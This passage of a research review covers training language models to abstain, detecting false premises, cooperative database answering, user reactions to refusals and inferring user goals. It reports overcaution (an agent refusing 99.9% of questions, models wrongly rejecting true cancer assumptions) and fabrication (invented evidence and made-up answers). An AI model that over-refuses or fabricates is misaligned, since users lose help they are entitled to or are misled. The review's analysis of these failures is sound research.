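In the earlier table, this reward reduced the share of right answers by 7.8 percentage points compared with the correctness-only reward, but it reduced the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. That is worthwhile if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a right one. On questions that almost no method got right, the model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered wrongly the other 15.5%.

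The gains also carried over to other question sets better than those from fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues trained on one set and found fewer wrong answers on all four. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the model abstained on only 2.7% and its accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%. One likely reason is that the reward for answering changes as the model learns. Once the model starts to get a type of question right, answering earns a higher reward than abstaining. In fine-tuning, an "I don't know" label stays in the training data even after the model has learned the answer.

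Wei and colleagues also tried giving 0.5 or −0.5 points for abstaining. The higher reward raised abstention on their main test from 24.0% to 33.7%, and the lower one cut it to 15.4%. They conclude that 0 is best, but they measured success as right answers minus wrong ones, which also gives abstentions 0. An operator who considers mistakes more serious could reasonably choose differently.

### Why a small reward can cause constant refusal

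Even a small fixed reward for abstaining can teach a search agent to refuse almost every question. Zhang and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. Under this scoring, an agent should answer whenever it has more than a 5% chance of being right, but the agent trained from scratch refused 99.9% of the questions.

Yang and colleagues identify a flaw in GRPO that probably explains this. When none of the replies in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the refusal reward's size. Suppose four of eight replies are refusals and the other four are wrong. If refusals earn 0.05 and wrong answers earn 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.025, so refusals get an advantage of +1 and wrong answers get −1. A refusal reward of 0.5 gives the same advantages. An agent that is rarely right at first is therefore pushed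 strongly to refuse, even if the reward for refusing is small.

Zhang and colleagues' solution, AWA-RL, varies the reward for refusing by question. They measure the share of attempts, p, on which an existing agent not trained to abstain gets each training question right. The reward for refusing is then 1 − p^γ, where γ (the "courage" factor) is set between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, the reward is 0.45 for a question the agent gets right 5% of the time, but only 0.13 for one it gets right half the time. At that setting, if the agent's chance of being right stays at p, it should answer when p is above about 0.25. The method also lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

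The next table compares agents that had first learned from worked examples, using averages over three sets of multi-step questions.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Varies by question (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

The varying reward prevented about as many wrong answers as the fixed one but lost far fewer right answers. It is doubtful that this carries over to new questions. When Yang and colleagues tested an AWA-RL agent with its own standard instructions, it never abstained on questions whose evidence had been deleted. Their search setup may have differed from the one in training, but an agent that has learned to recognise missing evidence should cope with such a change.

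Yang and colleagues preserve the size of the reward by not dividing by the standard deviation. They also train on versions of the collection in which they have repeated, changed or deleted the evidence, or surrounded it with copies of a true or false claim. The agent first learns from demonstrations of careful searching. During reinforcement learning, it gets 1 point for a right answer backed by the original source or for abstaining when the source is gone, and loses 0.1 for a wrong answer.

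This roughly halved the share of right answers that switched in response to eight false copies, from 58.8% to 28.9%. The improvement held with two search methods not used in training. The gain in abstention was much smaller. The trained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of the questions with deleted evidence, less than the untrained model's 49.2%, and on 27.8% of those with the evidence intact. Llama 3.1 8B did better, abstaining on 52.5% of the questions with deleted evidence and 25.0% of those with it intact.

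### Rewarding accurate confidence

All these rewards build one trade-off between mistakes and refusals into the model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead train a model to give an answer together with its confidence q, so that the developer can decide later when to withhold the answer. The reward is

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

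This does not work with every measure of confidence. A common alternative, the logarithmic score, replaces the squared term with −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If an answer has an even chance of being right, the model then averages at best 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better, scoring 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step questions, some with the evidence removed. Their reward led to a calibration error of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a correctness-only reward, with almost the same accuracy (62.1% against 63.0%). The improvement carried over only partly to six other question sets, where calibration error averaged 21 points, compared with 46 for the correctness-only reward and 40 for the untrained model. An error of 21 points is too large for a developer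 who wants to show only answers with at least an 80% chance of being right.

The training itself causes no false refusals, because the model always gives an answer. False refusals depend on the confidence threshold the developer sets. On the six other sets, the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68, so any threshold that blocks most wrong answers would also block many right ones.

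### Models that notice missing information and answer anyway

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often reasoning models notice that a question lacks information but answer it anyway. The researchers had a language model read other models' reasoning and record whether those models had noticed the missing information, then checked whether the final reply abstained.

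Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the problem but did not remove it. It raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's abstention rate on incomplete questions from 21.1% to 63.6%. After training, the model detected the missing information in 77.8% of cases, so in at least 14% of cases it detected the gap and answered anyway. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 detected the missing information in 64.7% of cases after training and abstained in 52.7%.

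Judge-Then-Solve, a method proposed by Gu and colleagues, makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. The model lists what the question provides, checks whether anything is missing and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it has to stop reasoning and abstain. The model learns this format from examples, and then reinforcement learning rewards it for acting on its verdict and for reaching the right result. A smaller reward discourages long reasoning when the model fails to abstain on an incomplete question.

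After this training, the models abstained nearly 100% of the time when they had noticed that information was missing. That figure excludes cases where they overlooked missing information and cases where they wrongly judged a complete question unanswerable.

The reward does discourage false refusals, perhaps too strongly. Leaving aside the parts for format and length, it works out as follows:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
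|---|---|---|---|
| Complete question | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Incomplete question | – | 1 | 2 |

On a complete question, even a wrong answer earns more than abstaining. Let a again be the probability that the question has an answer, and r the probability that the model's answer is right if it does. Answering earns 1 + ar on average and abstaining earns 2(1 − a), so answering earns more whenever a > 1/(2 + r). A model that is 60% sure a question is complete therefore earns more on average by answering, even if it has no chance of being right. This reward can teach a model to abstain when the question lacks information, but it still favours guessing when the model does not know the answer.

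## What to reply when a question rests on a false assumption or nothing matches

A model that has learned to abstain still has to decide what to say, and a bare refusal often leaves out what the user most needs to know. If the question rests on a false assumption, the user may go on believing it. If a search found nothing, the user cannot tell which part of the request to change. Database researchers worked on both problems decades before language models existed.

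### Answers that are correct but misleading

In the late 1970s, S. Jerrold Kaplan of the University of Pennsylvania built CO-OP, a program that answered English questions from a database. Kaplan described it in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* and later in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982).

CO-OP was meant to avoid what Kaplan calls stonewalling. In Kaplan's example, a user asks an ordinary system which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and it returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and the system answers no. It then reports that zero people passed. The system says that the course did not run that term only when the user asks whether it did. Every answer is correct, but the first suggests that all the students passed.

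The empty list could mislead because it was a true answer. Some questions have no true direct answer if their assumption is false. For example, naming any day in reply to "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" implies that John has lessons. But "no" is a true answer to "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" even if Sandy never took the exams. Kaplan calls this second kind of assumption a presumption. The person asking evidently believes that Sandy took the exams, since anyone who knew otherwise would already know the answer.

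CO-OP finds false presumptions by breaking the question into parts. It treats the CIS500 question as a chain of four sets (students, Fs, CIS500 and spring 1977) linked by the relationships in the sentence. It runs the whole query first and, if nothing matches, runs each connected part of the chain as a separate query, because the user has assumed that every part matches something. The table shows this method on a database in which CIS500 was taught in other terms but not in spring 1977.

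| Part of the question | Matches |
|---|---|
| Students | Yes |
| Fs | Yes |
| CIS500 | Yes |
| Spring 1977 | Yes |
| Students who got Fs | Yes |
| Fs in CIS500 | Yes, in other terms |
| CIS500 in spring 1977 | **None** |
| Students who got Fs in CIS500 | Yes, in other terms |
| Fs in CIS500 in spring 1977 | **None** |

Two parts of the question match nothing, but the longer one matches nothing only because it contains the shorter one. CO-OP reports the smallest part that matches nothing, so its reply would be roughly "I don't know of any CIS500 in spring 1977." The user learns this after one question instead of four. If the course had run and nobody had failed, the smallest such part would have been "Fs in CIS500 in spring 1977", and the reply would have correctly suggested that everyone passed.

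The method needs no special knowledge of universities. CO-OP checks the parts of a query only after an empty result, so it adds no delay to queries that succeed, but it misses false assumptions in questions that still match something. For example, when a user asked for "the contact" at NASA Headquarters, CO-OP listed a different contact for each project without pointing out that there were several.

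CO-OP also depends on the database being complete. If CIS500 ran but a clerk forgot to enter it, CO-OP would find the same smallest failing part. The reply "I don't know of any" would still be accurate, but "CIS500 did not run" would be false.

Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker (1992), in *An Overview of Cooperative Answering*, relate this work to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, by which speakers should say only what they have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, be relevant, and be clear. A bare "none" meets the first maxim but not the second. Aravind Joshi, who worked with Kaplan, extended the first maxim so that speakers should also avoid true statements that may imply something they believe to be false.

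### Explaining an empty result

Finding the smallest failing part can take many queries. A request with n conditions has 2ⁿ − 2 smaller combinations of conditions, which is 14 for four conditions and 1,022 for ten. If the ten conditions form a chain, checking only connected parts reduces this to 54. Godfrey (1998) points out in *Minimization in Cooperative Response to Failing Database Queries* that a query may have several smallest failing parts. Godfrey also suggests identifying the largest part of the query that succeeds, which gives the user a starting point for a new query.

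A system can sometimes explain an empty result better by stating a general rule than by reporting that nothing matched. If someone asks which professors take a certain course, the system could answer "none", but a better reply is that professors teach courses and students take them. The user then knows that the query will never return a result, whatever data the university adds.

Motro's *Query Generalization* proposes a way to tell a mistaken question from a sensible one that happens to have no matches. Someone who asks for female employees earning more than $30,000 may accept that there are none, but probably expects that some employees earn that much. When a query returns nothing, the method tries slightly broader versions of it. If they all find something, it treats the original empty result as genuine and offers the broader results as partial answers. If one of them also finds nothing,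 the user is probably mistaken about something, and the method keeps broadening that version until it reaches the broadest one that still finds nothing.

Motro's example is a request for Rubinstein's recordings of Chopin's Piano Concerto No. 3. Removing the pianist's name still gives no results, because Chopin wrote no third piano concerto. The system can then report that it has no recordings of that concerto by anyone, which points to the mistake. But a small catalogue could also lack a concerto that does exist. Motro accepts that only a complete list of Chopin's works would let the system say that the concerto does not exist.

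### Near matches

Broadening, or relaxing, a query can also produce an alternative the user might accept. Gaasterland and colleagues describe a request for a flight from Orly airport in Paris to Dulles airport near Washington between 17:00 and 21:00. No flight meets all three conditions, but there is one at 21:05. The other two flights in this table are invented.

| Condition relaxed | New search | Near match |
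|---|---|---|
| Time | Orly to Dulles, 16:00 to 22:00 | 21:05, Orly to Dulles |
| Departure airport | Any Paris airport to Dulles, 17:00 to 21:00 | 18:30, Charles de Gaulle to Dulles |
| Arrival airport | Orly to any airport near Washington, 17:00 to 21:00 | 19:15, Orly to Baltimore |

A good reply would state that no flight meets all three conditions, then list these flights and mark how each differs from the request. If the system replied only "There is a flight to Dulles at 18:30", the traveller would assume that it left from Orly and might go to the wrong airport. That reply is true, but it misleads in the same way as the empty list of failing students. The 21:05 flight is safer to offer because its time shows the traveller how it differs from the request.

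Software can also relax a request even though no one designed it to. For example, the people-search service described earlier ignored a company-size filter and didn't disclose this.

Choosing which condition to relax is hard. Motro discusses a search for apartments in Santa Monica that finds none. The database records many facts about the city, including its mayor, but only some of them matter to a tenant. Motro's system needs a list of the relevant ones, such as rent control, pollution and beach access, so that it can look for other places that match Santa Monica on those. Gaasterland and colleagues separate firm requirements from preferences, which a system may drop if it has to. A request's wording often doesn't show which conditions are preferences, so the system has to ask about the user's purpose or infer it.

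A system can also answer the part of a question that its data support. When a user asked CO-OP what NASA Headquarters sponsored in numerical methods, CO-OP found nothing and detected no false presumption. It reported this, then listed everything that NASA Headquarters sponsored in other areas. According to *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, transcripts of natural dialogue show that a single helpful reply from a person also typically does several things, such as answering the question, identifying a misconception and suggesting an alternative.

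### Correcting an assumption is harder than abstaining

If a user asks which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, a chatbot could abstain or point out that there was none. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer but leaves the user thinking the film exists. Correcting the user is more useful, but the chatbot needs good reason to think the assumption is false, because a mistaken correction is also a wrong answer. AbstentionBench counts both replies as abstention, so its scores on false-premise questions do not show how often models corrected the false assumption.

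Three datasets from 2023 established false presuppositions as a test for language models. CREPE is the set of Reddit questions that Wagner used to test internal classifiers. (QA)² took its questions from real search-engine queries. FalseQA fine-tuned models on questions with false and true premises, and added ordinary questions so that the models would not lose their ability to answer.

Later methods improved on such tests, but often by challenging sound questions too. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared direct answering with a range of these methods, including FalseQA's training recipe. They used CREPE, (QA)² and two other datasets, and scored replies from 1 to 5. A reply scored 5 if it clearly identified and explained a false presupposition or, when the question was sound, did not try to correct anything. In almost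 every setting, the methods that did better on false presuppositions did worse on sound questions.

Many of the methods list a question's assumptions and then check each one. To find out why these methods failed, Wang and colleagues gave models the correct list of assumptions and tested only how well they checked it. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash, the largest model they tested, on questions about cancer (Cancer-Myth) and questions generated from a database of facts (Syn-QA²).

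| Questions and evidence | False assumptions rejected | True assumptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, no documents | 93% | 33% |
| Cancer-Myth, web search | 96% | 31% |
| Syn-QA², no documents | 92% | 74% |
| Syn-QA², web search | 94% | 76% |

The model rejected nearly all the false assumptions, but it also rejected most of the true ones about cancer. When the model had web search, adding reasoning lowered the share of true cancer assumptions it accepted from 31% to 21%.

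These errors matter more in everyday use than in the tests, because most real questions are sound. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions that people had asked chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13. If each question had one assumption and Gemini performed as it did with web search on Syn-QA², it would correct 12 of those 13. It would also wrongly challenge about 21 of the 87 sound questions, so nearly two-thirds of its corrections would be mistaken.

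When Wang and colleagues weighted their scores by the 13% figure, simply answering the question was the best method overall. That result assumes that a needless correction is as bad as a missed false presupposition. In the example above, checking would be worthwhile if missing a false presupposition did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless correction. Missing one about cancer treatment could easily do that much harm, and Wang and colleagues expect false presuppositions to be more common in medicine. But the model also wrongly rejected many more true assumptions about cancer, so the ratio would have to be higher there.

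Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to models that reject whatever they cannot prove. CO-OP's wording suggests a partial remedy. A model that finds no support for an assumption can say that it could not confirm it, then answer as far as possible. It can give a firm correction only when it has evidence against the assumption. An unnecessary note that an assumption is unconfirmed would do much less harm than telling a patient that a true belief is false.

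### Assumptions that users state strongly

The way a user expresses an assumption also affects whether a model challenges it. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition. The weakest asks neutrally about the claim, the next two express a tentative and a firm belief in it, and the strongest two request or demand an article supporting it. A language model judged whether each reply agreed with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Replies were correct if they agreed with true claims, disagreed with false ones and stayed neutral on partly true ones.

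The table gives the share of correct responses for four models, averaged over the five levels. Each cell shows the result without reasoning (with minimal reasoning for GPT-5 Mini), then the result with reasoning.

| Model | True claims | False claims | Partly true claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 77% → 70% | 55% → 67% | 7% → 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74% → 74% | 63% → 68% | 22% → 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70% → 83% | 72% → 73% | 19% → 5% |
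| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% → 86% | 69% → 74% | 4% → 4% |

Reasoning helped every model reject false claims, though part of Qwen's gain came from disagreeing more often in general. It also led to fewer neutral replies, which helps explain why GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on partly true claims. On AbstentionBench, training for reasoning made models abstain less. A model can therefore withhold judgement less often and still correct more mistakes.

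The reasoning versions of the six models in the study failed to reject 26% to 42% of false claims. This rose to between 37% and 70% when the user demanded an article with evidence. The higher figures are less relevant to question answering, because a model may treat such a demand as a persuasive writing task. Even so, some replies were clearly unacceptable because they contained invented evidence. The researchers found this in about 12% of the 240 replies they read from two open models that supported false claims, almost always in response to the two strongest levels. In 57% of the 240 replies, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, but it usually still reached a confident wrong conclusion.

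Most of these tests use false statements of fact, but a user can also be mistaken about how to do something. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang et al., 2026) collects 8,115 such requests. In one, a user asks how to thicken icing that keeps sliding off cupcakes, when the real problem is that the cakes are still warm. The best models identified the misconception in at most 63% of cases, compared with 79% to 90% for answers people wrote on technical forums. The comparison favours people, because the researchers chose forum threads in which someone had pointed out this type of mistake. On 102 requests that models were unlikely to have seen in training, the best model identified 52% of the misconceptions, compared with 79% for people.

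In a multiple-choice version, the models chose the response that addressed the real problem up to 84% of the time, but they wrote such responses themselves much less often. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that can process images have similar trouble with false premises.

### How users respond to doubt and refusal

An honest reply helps only if it changes what the user believes or does. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Relying less on a model helps only when its answer is wrong, so it should express doubt only when its answer is more likely to be wrong. In another experiment the paper cites, a chatbot playing a fictional person invented answers to 52% of unanswerable questions.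 Users accepted the invented answers more than half the time and were more likely to get those questions wrong.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could increase trust even when they gave the answer little support. Explanations sometimes made people rely more on advice without improving their decisions.

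Users often dislike refusals even when the alternative is a wrong answer. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions each, with replies. The replies were right or wrong, and most participants also saw some refusals. On average, participants rated the wrong answers less accurate than the right ones but were still more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals. Satisfaction with answers, right or wrong, averaged about 1.9 points higher than satisfaction with refusals on a five-point scale.

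Explaining that the system had found too little information or conflicting information made refusals more satisfying when they were rare. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When four replies were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. Developers therefore cannot rely on explanations to make frequent refusals acceptable.

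Refusals also did not make participants rate the system's other answers as more accurate. This was reasonable, because half of those answers were wrong however often the system refused. A system that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might earn more trust over time. Participants also lost nothing by believing a wrong answer, so they had little reason to value caution. Still, developers who train models on users' ratings may be rewarding fabrication over honest refusal.

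People who consider themselves experts may respond differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with advice from an AI. The AI told one group beforehand that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, then withheld advice on two of their first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

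| Self-rated expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, but the fall in the second row could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues found signs that abstention made the task less tiring for self-rated experts, who otherwise had to keep weighing the advice against their own judgement. Another possible explanation is that the AI that always advised was more annoying, because where the other AI abstained, it recommended one good option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one.

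Switching also did not always improve a decision, because each problem had two good options and the AI often recommended moving from one to the other. An exploratory analysis suggested that abstention did make the self-rated experts more accurate, because they became more likely to accept advice that corrected a mistake. The AI's advice was always sound and was withheld at random, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a system that abstains because it is unsure.

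## Working out what the user wants to achieve

When a question has no answer, a system can often still offer something useful, but what is useful depends on why the user asked. In the flight example, no flight met all the traveller's conditions, and the system found three near matches. Someone changing planes at Orly needs the 21:05 from that airport. Someone in central Paris who has to reach Washington as early as possible would prefer the 18:30 from Charles de Gaulle, and someone visiting family in Baltimore might be happiest with the 19:15. If one flight had met all the conditions, the system could have named it without knowing the traveller's reasons.

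### The reference interview

Librarians deal with the same problem through the reference interview, a conversation in which they find out what a user needs before they look for it. The user's first question often doesn't match that need. The librarian gets a general picture of the problem, confirms the exact question, provides help, and then checks that the help was what the user wanted. The steps can repeat, since a clearer question may call for more background. Open questions and paraphrasing encourage the user to explain more.

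Suppose someone asks a librarian where the veterinary books are, and the library has none. "We have none" fully answers the question, but the person may have a dog on prednisone and want to check the dose. A librarian who learns this can suggest calling the vet who prescribed the drug, which is safer than relying on a book. If the person were choosing a career, a guide to university courses would be more useful.

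Librarians, too, often fail to work out what users want. Unobtrusive studies of library visits suggest that only about 55% to 65% of users leave satisfied and willing to return. A common mistake is to skip the final check. Some people are too shy or embarrassed to explain what they want, so a system that could infer it from the question would help them most.

### Inferring a plan from a question

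Plan recognition means inferring a person's goals and plans from their actions, including the questions they ask. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, gives the example "Do you have a watch?" Someone who just looked at a bare wrist wants to know the time. Someone arguing with a friend about watches wants to know the make. Someone trying to escape from a burning room with duct tape and a pencil may need the watch itself, so a plain "yes" is the right reply.

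In the late 1970s, James Allen studied conversations at the information booth of a Toronto train station and wrote a program that took the role of the clerk. *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, by Allen and Perrault, shows how the program could interpret "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?"

1. Taken literally, the passenger wants to know whether the clerk knows the departure time.
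2. People who want to know whether something is true often want it to be true, so the passenger plausibly wants the clerk to know the time.
3. The clerk has to know the time in order to tell anyone, so the passenger plausibly wants the clerk to tell them.
4. The effect of being told is knowing, so the passenger plausibly wants to know the time.

The clerk therefore replies, "Yes, at 3:15." Each step is only plausible, and the program rates the alternatives. For example, it lowers the rating of any interpretation in which someone is trying to achieve something they believe is already true. If the passenger obviously knows that the clerk has the timetable, the literal reading becomes unlikely. But a parent leaving a child at the station might ask the child the same question and want only a yes or no.

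How the clerk interprets the question matters when the clerk does not know the time. If the passenger only wanted to know whether the clerk knew, "no" is enough. If the passenger was really asking for the time, the clerk also owes an explanation for not giving it.

The program then looks for obstacles, which are goals in the inferred plan that the speaker can't easily achieve without help. In a typical exchange Blaylock quotes, a passenger asks when the Montreal train leaves and the clerk replies, "3:15 at gate 7." The passenger asked only for the time but probably plans to board the train, which requires going to the right gate.

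Looking for obstacles can also reveal that a correct answer is useless. If a driver asks for the nearest petrol station, "two blocks east" may be true, but it wastes the driver's time if the station is closed. Someone who infers that the driver needs fuel will say that the station is closed and suggest another. The literal answer would mislead, as in Kaplan's example of the course that never ran.

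Allen's program handled only one utterance at a time, and the number of possible chains of inference grew too fast for it to handle larger subjects. Sandra Carberry's later program, which advised students about courses, gradually inferred the user's goals over several utterances. But according to Blaylock, researchers had typically tested plan recognition on subjects with fewer than 100 goals, and writing out the plans by hand was slow. One system handled up to 500,000 goals, but many were combinations of simpler ones, and it inferred only what the user wanted, not the steps the user had in mind.

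### When the user's plan would not work

Early programs assumed that users and systems had the same beliefs about how things work. Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference* (1986) dropped this assumption. In Pollack's account, a person has a plan if they intend to take certain actions, believe they can take them, and believe that the actions will achieve the goal. Some of those beliefs may be false, so people can have plans that are bound to fail.

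In Pollack's example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to set the file's permissions so that only faculty members can read it. This setting keeps a person out if they are neither on the faculty nor the system manager. The right reply depends on what the user has misunderstood.

| The user's mistake | A useful reply |
|---|---|
| The faculty-only setting does not exist | Explain this, and suggest moving the file to a password-protected directory |
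| The user does not know that Tom is the system manager | Give the command, but explain that Tom is the system manager |
| The user does not know that the system manager can read every file | Give the command, but explain that permissions do not apply to the system manager |

The first reply includes a substitute only because the user stated the purpose. If the user had asked only for the setting, the system could have replied that it didn't exist, but would have had no reason to suggest a password.

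To find the mistake, Pollack's program, SPIRIT, looks for a belief that would explain why the user expects the plan to work. One possibility is that the user knows both conditions but is wrong about Tom. Another is that the user's version of the rule is missing a condition, such as the one about the system manager. If the program can't plausibly attribute any such belief to the user, Pollack calls the question incoherent. For example, if someone says "I want to talk to Kathy, so I need to find out how to stand on my head", a listener could only ask what they mean.

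SPIRIT was a demonstration that handled a few examples about computer mail. When its beliefs conflicted with the user's, it treated its own as complete and correct. A language model can't safely do that because it may be wrong, like the model that rejected most of the true assumptions about cancer.

### Sorting searches by purpose

A search engine usually has too few words to reconstruct the user's plan, but it may be able to identify a broad kind of purpose. *A taxonomy of web search* (Broder, 2002) distinguishes three kinds. People use navigational searches to reach a particular site, informational searches to find something to read, and transactional searches to do something on the web, such as shop or download a file.

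These purposes call for different substitutes when a search fails. Someone looking for the website of a company that has closed would have little use for another page on the same subject, but would find it useful to know that the company has closed. Someone who wanted to read about the company's products might be satisfied with another site, and a shopper might want another seller.

Broder estimated how common each purpose was among users of AltaVista, an early search engine, by surveying 3,190 users and inspecting 400 queries from its records.

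| Purpose | Survey | Query records |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

Both methods were rough. Only about 10% of the people who saw the survey answered it, and they weren't typical, since under 1% of their searches were sexual, compared with about 12% in the records. For the records, Broder had to infer the purpose of each search from its words, which he describes as "usually a wild guess". Under both methods, any search that did not fit the other two categories counted as informational.

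Later researchers disagreed about the categories and the proportions. Rose and Levinson (2004) replaced Broder's transactional category with "resource" searches. Jansen, Booth and Spink, in *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, used software to classify more than 1.5 million queries and found that over 80% were informational. Differences in method and definition probably explain much of the gap between this figure and Broder's. Rose (2004), in *Why Is Web Search So Hard... to Evaluate?*, gives the variety of users' goals as one reason that the quality of web search is hard to measure.

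### Learning purposes from clicks

Search engines can also infer what a user wants from what earlier users clicked. Lee, Liu and Cho (2005), in *Automatic Identification of User Goals in Web Search*, used the idea that people on a navigational search mostly click the same result, while clicks on an informational search are spread over many. For "pubmed", the name of a medical database, 88% of clicks went to one result. The spread can be summarised as the average rank of the clicked results, with the most-clicked result ranked first. A low average suggests a navigational search. If 90% of clicks go to the first result and 5% each to the next two, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 1.15. If clicks are spread evenly over ten results, it is 5.5.

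The other signal was the text of links. If most links labelled "bestbuy" lead to the retailer's own site, people who search for that word probably want the site. Each signal alone identified the purpose of about 80% of the test queries, and the two together identified 90%.

That 90% applies to an easier set of queries than people actually typed. Lee and colleagues began with 50 popular queries from a university computer science department and asked 28 graduate students what they would want from each one. For 23 of the queries, between 20% and 80% of the students had an informational purpose, so any single label would be wrong for at least a fifth of the students. Most of these 23 queries were names of software or people. Given the name of a program, some students wanted its official site, while others wanted reviews or advice. Lee and colleagues tested their method mainly on the 30 queries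 that were not names of software or people.

A larger study, *Automatic Query Type Identification Based on Click Through Information*, supports using clicks but not links. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had records of more than 80 million queries and correctly identified the purpose of about 80% of searches. Link text was available for only about 16% of the queries people made.

Clicks are likely to be least informative when a search has no good result. Rare queries produce few clicks, and users can only click on what the engine shows them. If they clicked on several poor results, a navigational search for a missing site would look informational.

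### Weighing possible goals

Probabilistic inference combines how common each goal is with how well it explains the user's words. If g is a possible goal and w is what the user typed, Bayes' rule gives

P(g | w) = P(g) × P(w | g) / Σ P(h) × P(w | h)

where the sum covers every goal h under consideration. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the system sees the words. P(w | g) is the likelihood, the probability that someone with that goal would use those words.

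The search "python eggs" could come from a snake keeper who wants to hatch some, or from a programmer, because an "egg" is also an old format for packaging Python code. Suppose 70% of a site's users are programmers and 30% are snake keepers, and that a programmer has a 2% chance of typing these words and a snake keeper has a 30% chance.

| User | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Probability given the words |
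|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.014/0.104 = 0.13 |
| Snake keeper | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.090/0.104 = 0.87 |

Most users are programmers, but a snake keeper is 15 times as likely as a programmer to use these words, so the user is probably a snake keeper. The result depends on the prior. On a site where only 3% of users kept snakes, the probability that the user was a snake keeper would be 0.32, and the system should favour the programmer. The two are equally likely when one user in 16 keeps snakes.

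The same calculation can include further evidence. Suppose the same user has just searched for "pip install", a command for installing Python code. If 20% of programmers but only 0.1% of snake keepers would have made that search, the products become 0.0028 and 0.00009, and the probability that the user is a programmer rises from 13% to 97%. This assumes that the two searches are independent once the goal is known. Small differences in wording can also matter. Blaylock points out that "Can you speak Spanish?" may be a question about ability or a request, but adding "please" means it can only be a request.

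The system then has to choose a reply, and knowing the most probable goal is not always enough to do so. Suppose that a page on hatching snakes is worth 1 point to a snake keeper and −1 point to a programmer, whose time it wastes. At the original probabilities, its expected value is 0.87 − 0.13, or about 0.7. A short reply that covers both meanings might be worth 0.8 to either user, which would make it the better choice. If the wrong page were worth 0 to the programmer instead of −1, the page on snakes would be slightly better, at 0.87.

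Blaylock describes a similar suggestion by van Beek and Cohen, who note that a system need not work out which of several plans the user has if one reply suits them all. Broder expected search engines to do something like this for a search such as "San Francisco" by offering hotel bookings, a map and the weather together.

Researchers had applied probabilistic methods to plan recognition by the time of Blaylock's review. One program learned to predict players' goals in an online adventure game from their actions. But in ordinary conversation nobody knows the true priors and likelihoods, so a calculated probability such as 0.87 is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it.

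### What a model of the user's purpose needs

To choose a good substitute, a system needs several kinds of information, and each of these methods supplies only some of them:

- **Possible goals.** Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if the right one is missing. Suppose that a tenth of the site's users are fans of the comedy group Monty Python, with a 10% chance of typing "python eggs" to find a sketch. If the proportions of the other users stay the same, the probability of a snake keeper falls from 0.87 to 0.78.
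- **The user's beliefs, including mistaken ones.** Without them, a system cannot explain why a user expects file permissions to keep Tom out.
- **Knowledge of how people do things.** A clerk who did not know that boarding a train involves finding a gate would have no reason to mention one.
- **Context.** The bare wrist and the search for "pip install" each changed the most likely meaning of the words.
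- **A measure of its own doubt.** The system needs this to decide whether to act on its best guess, cover several possibilities or ask the user.

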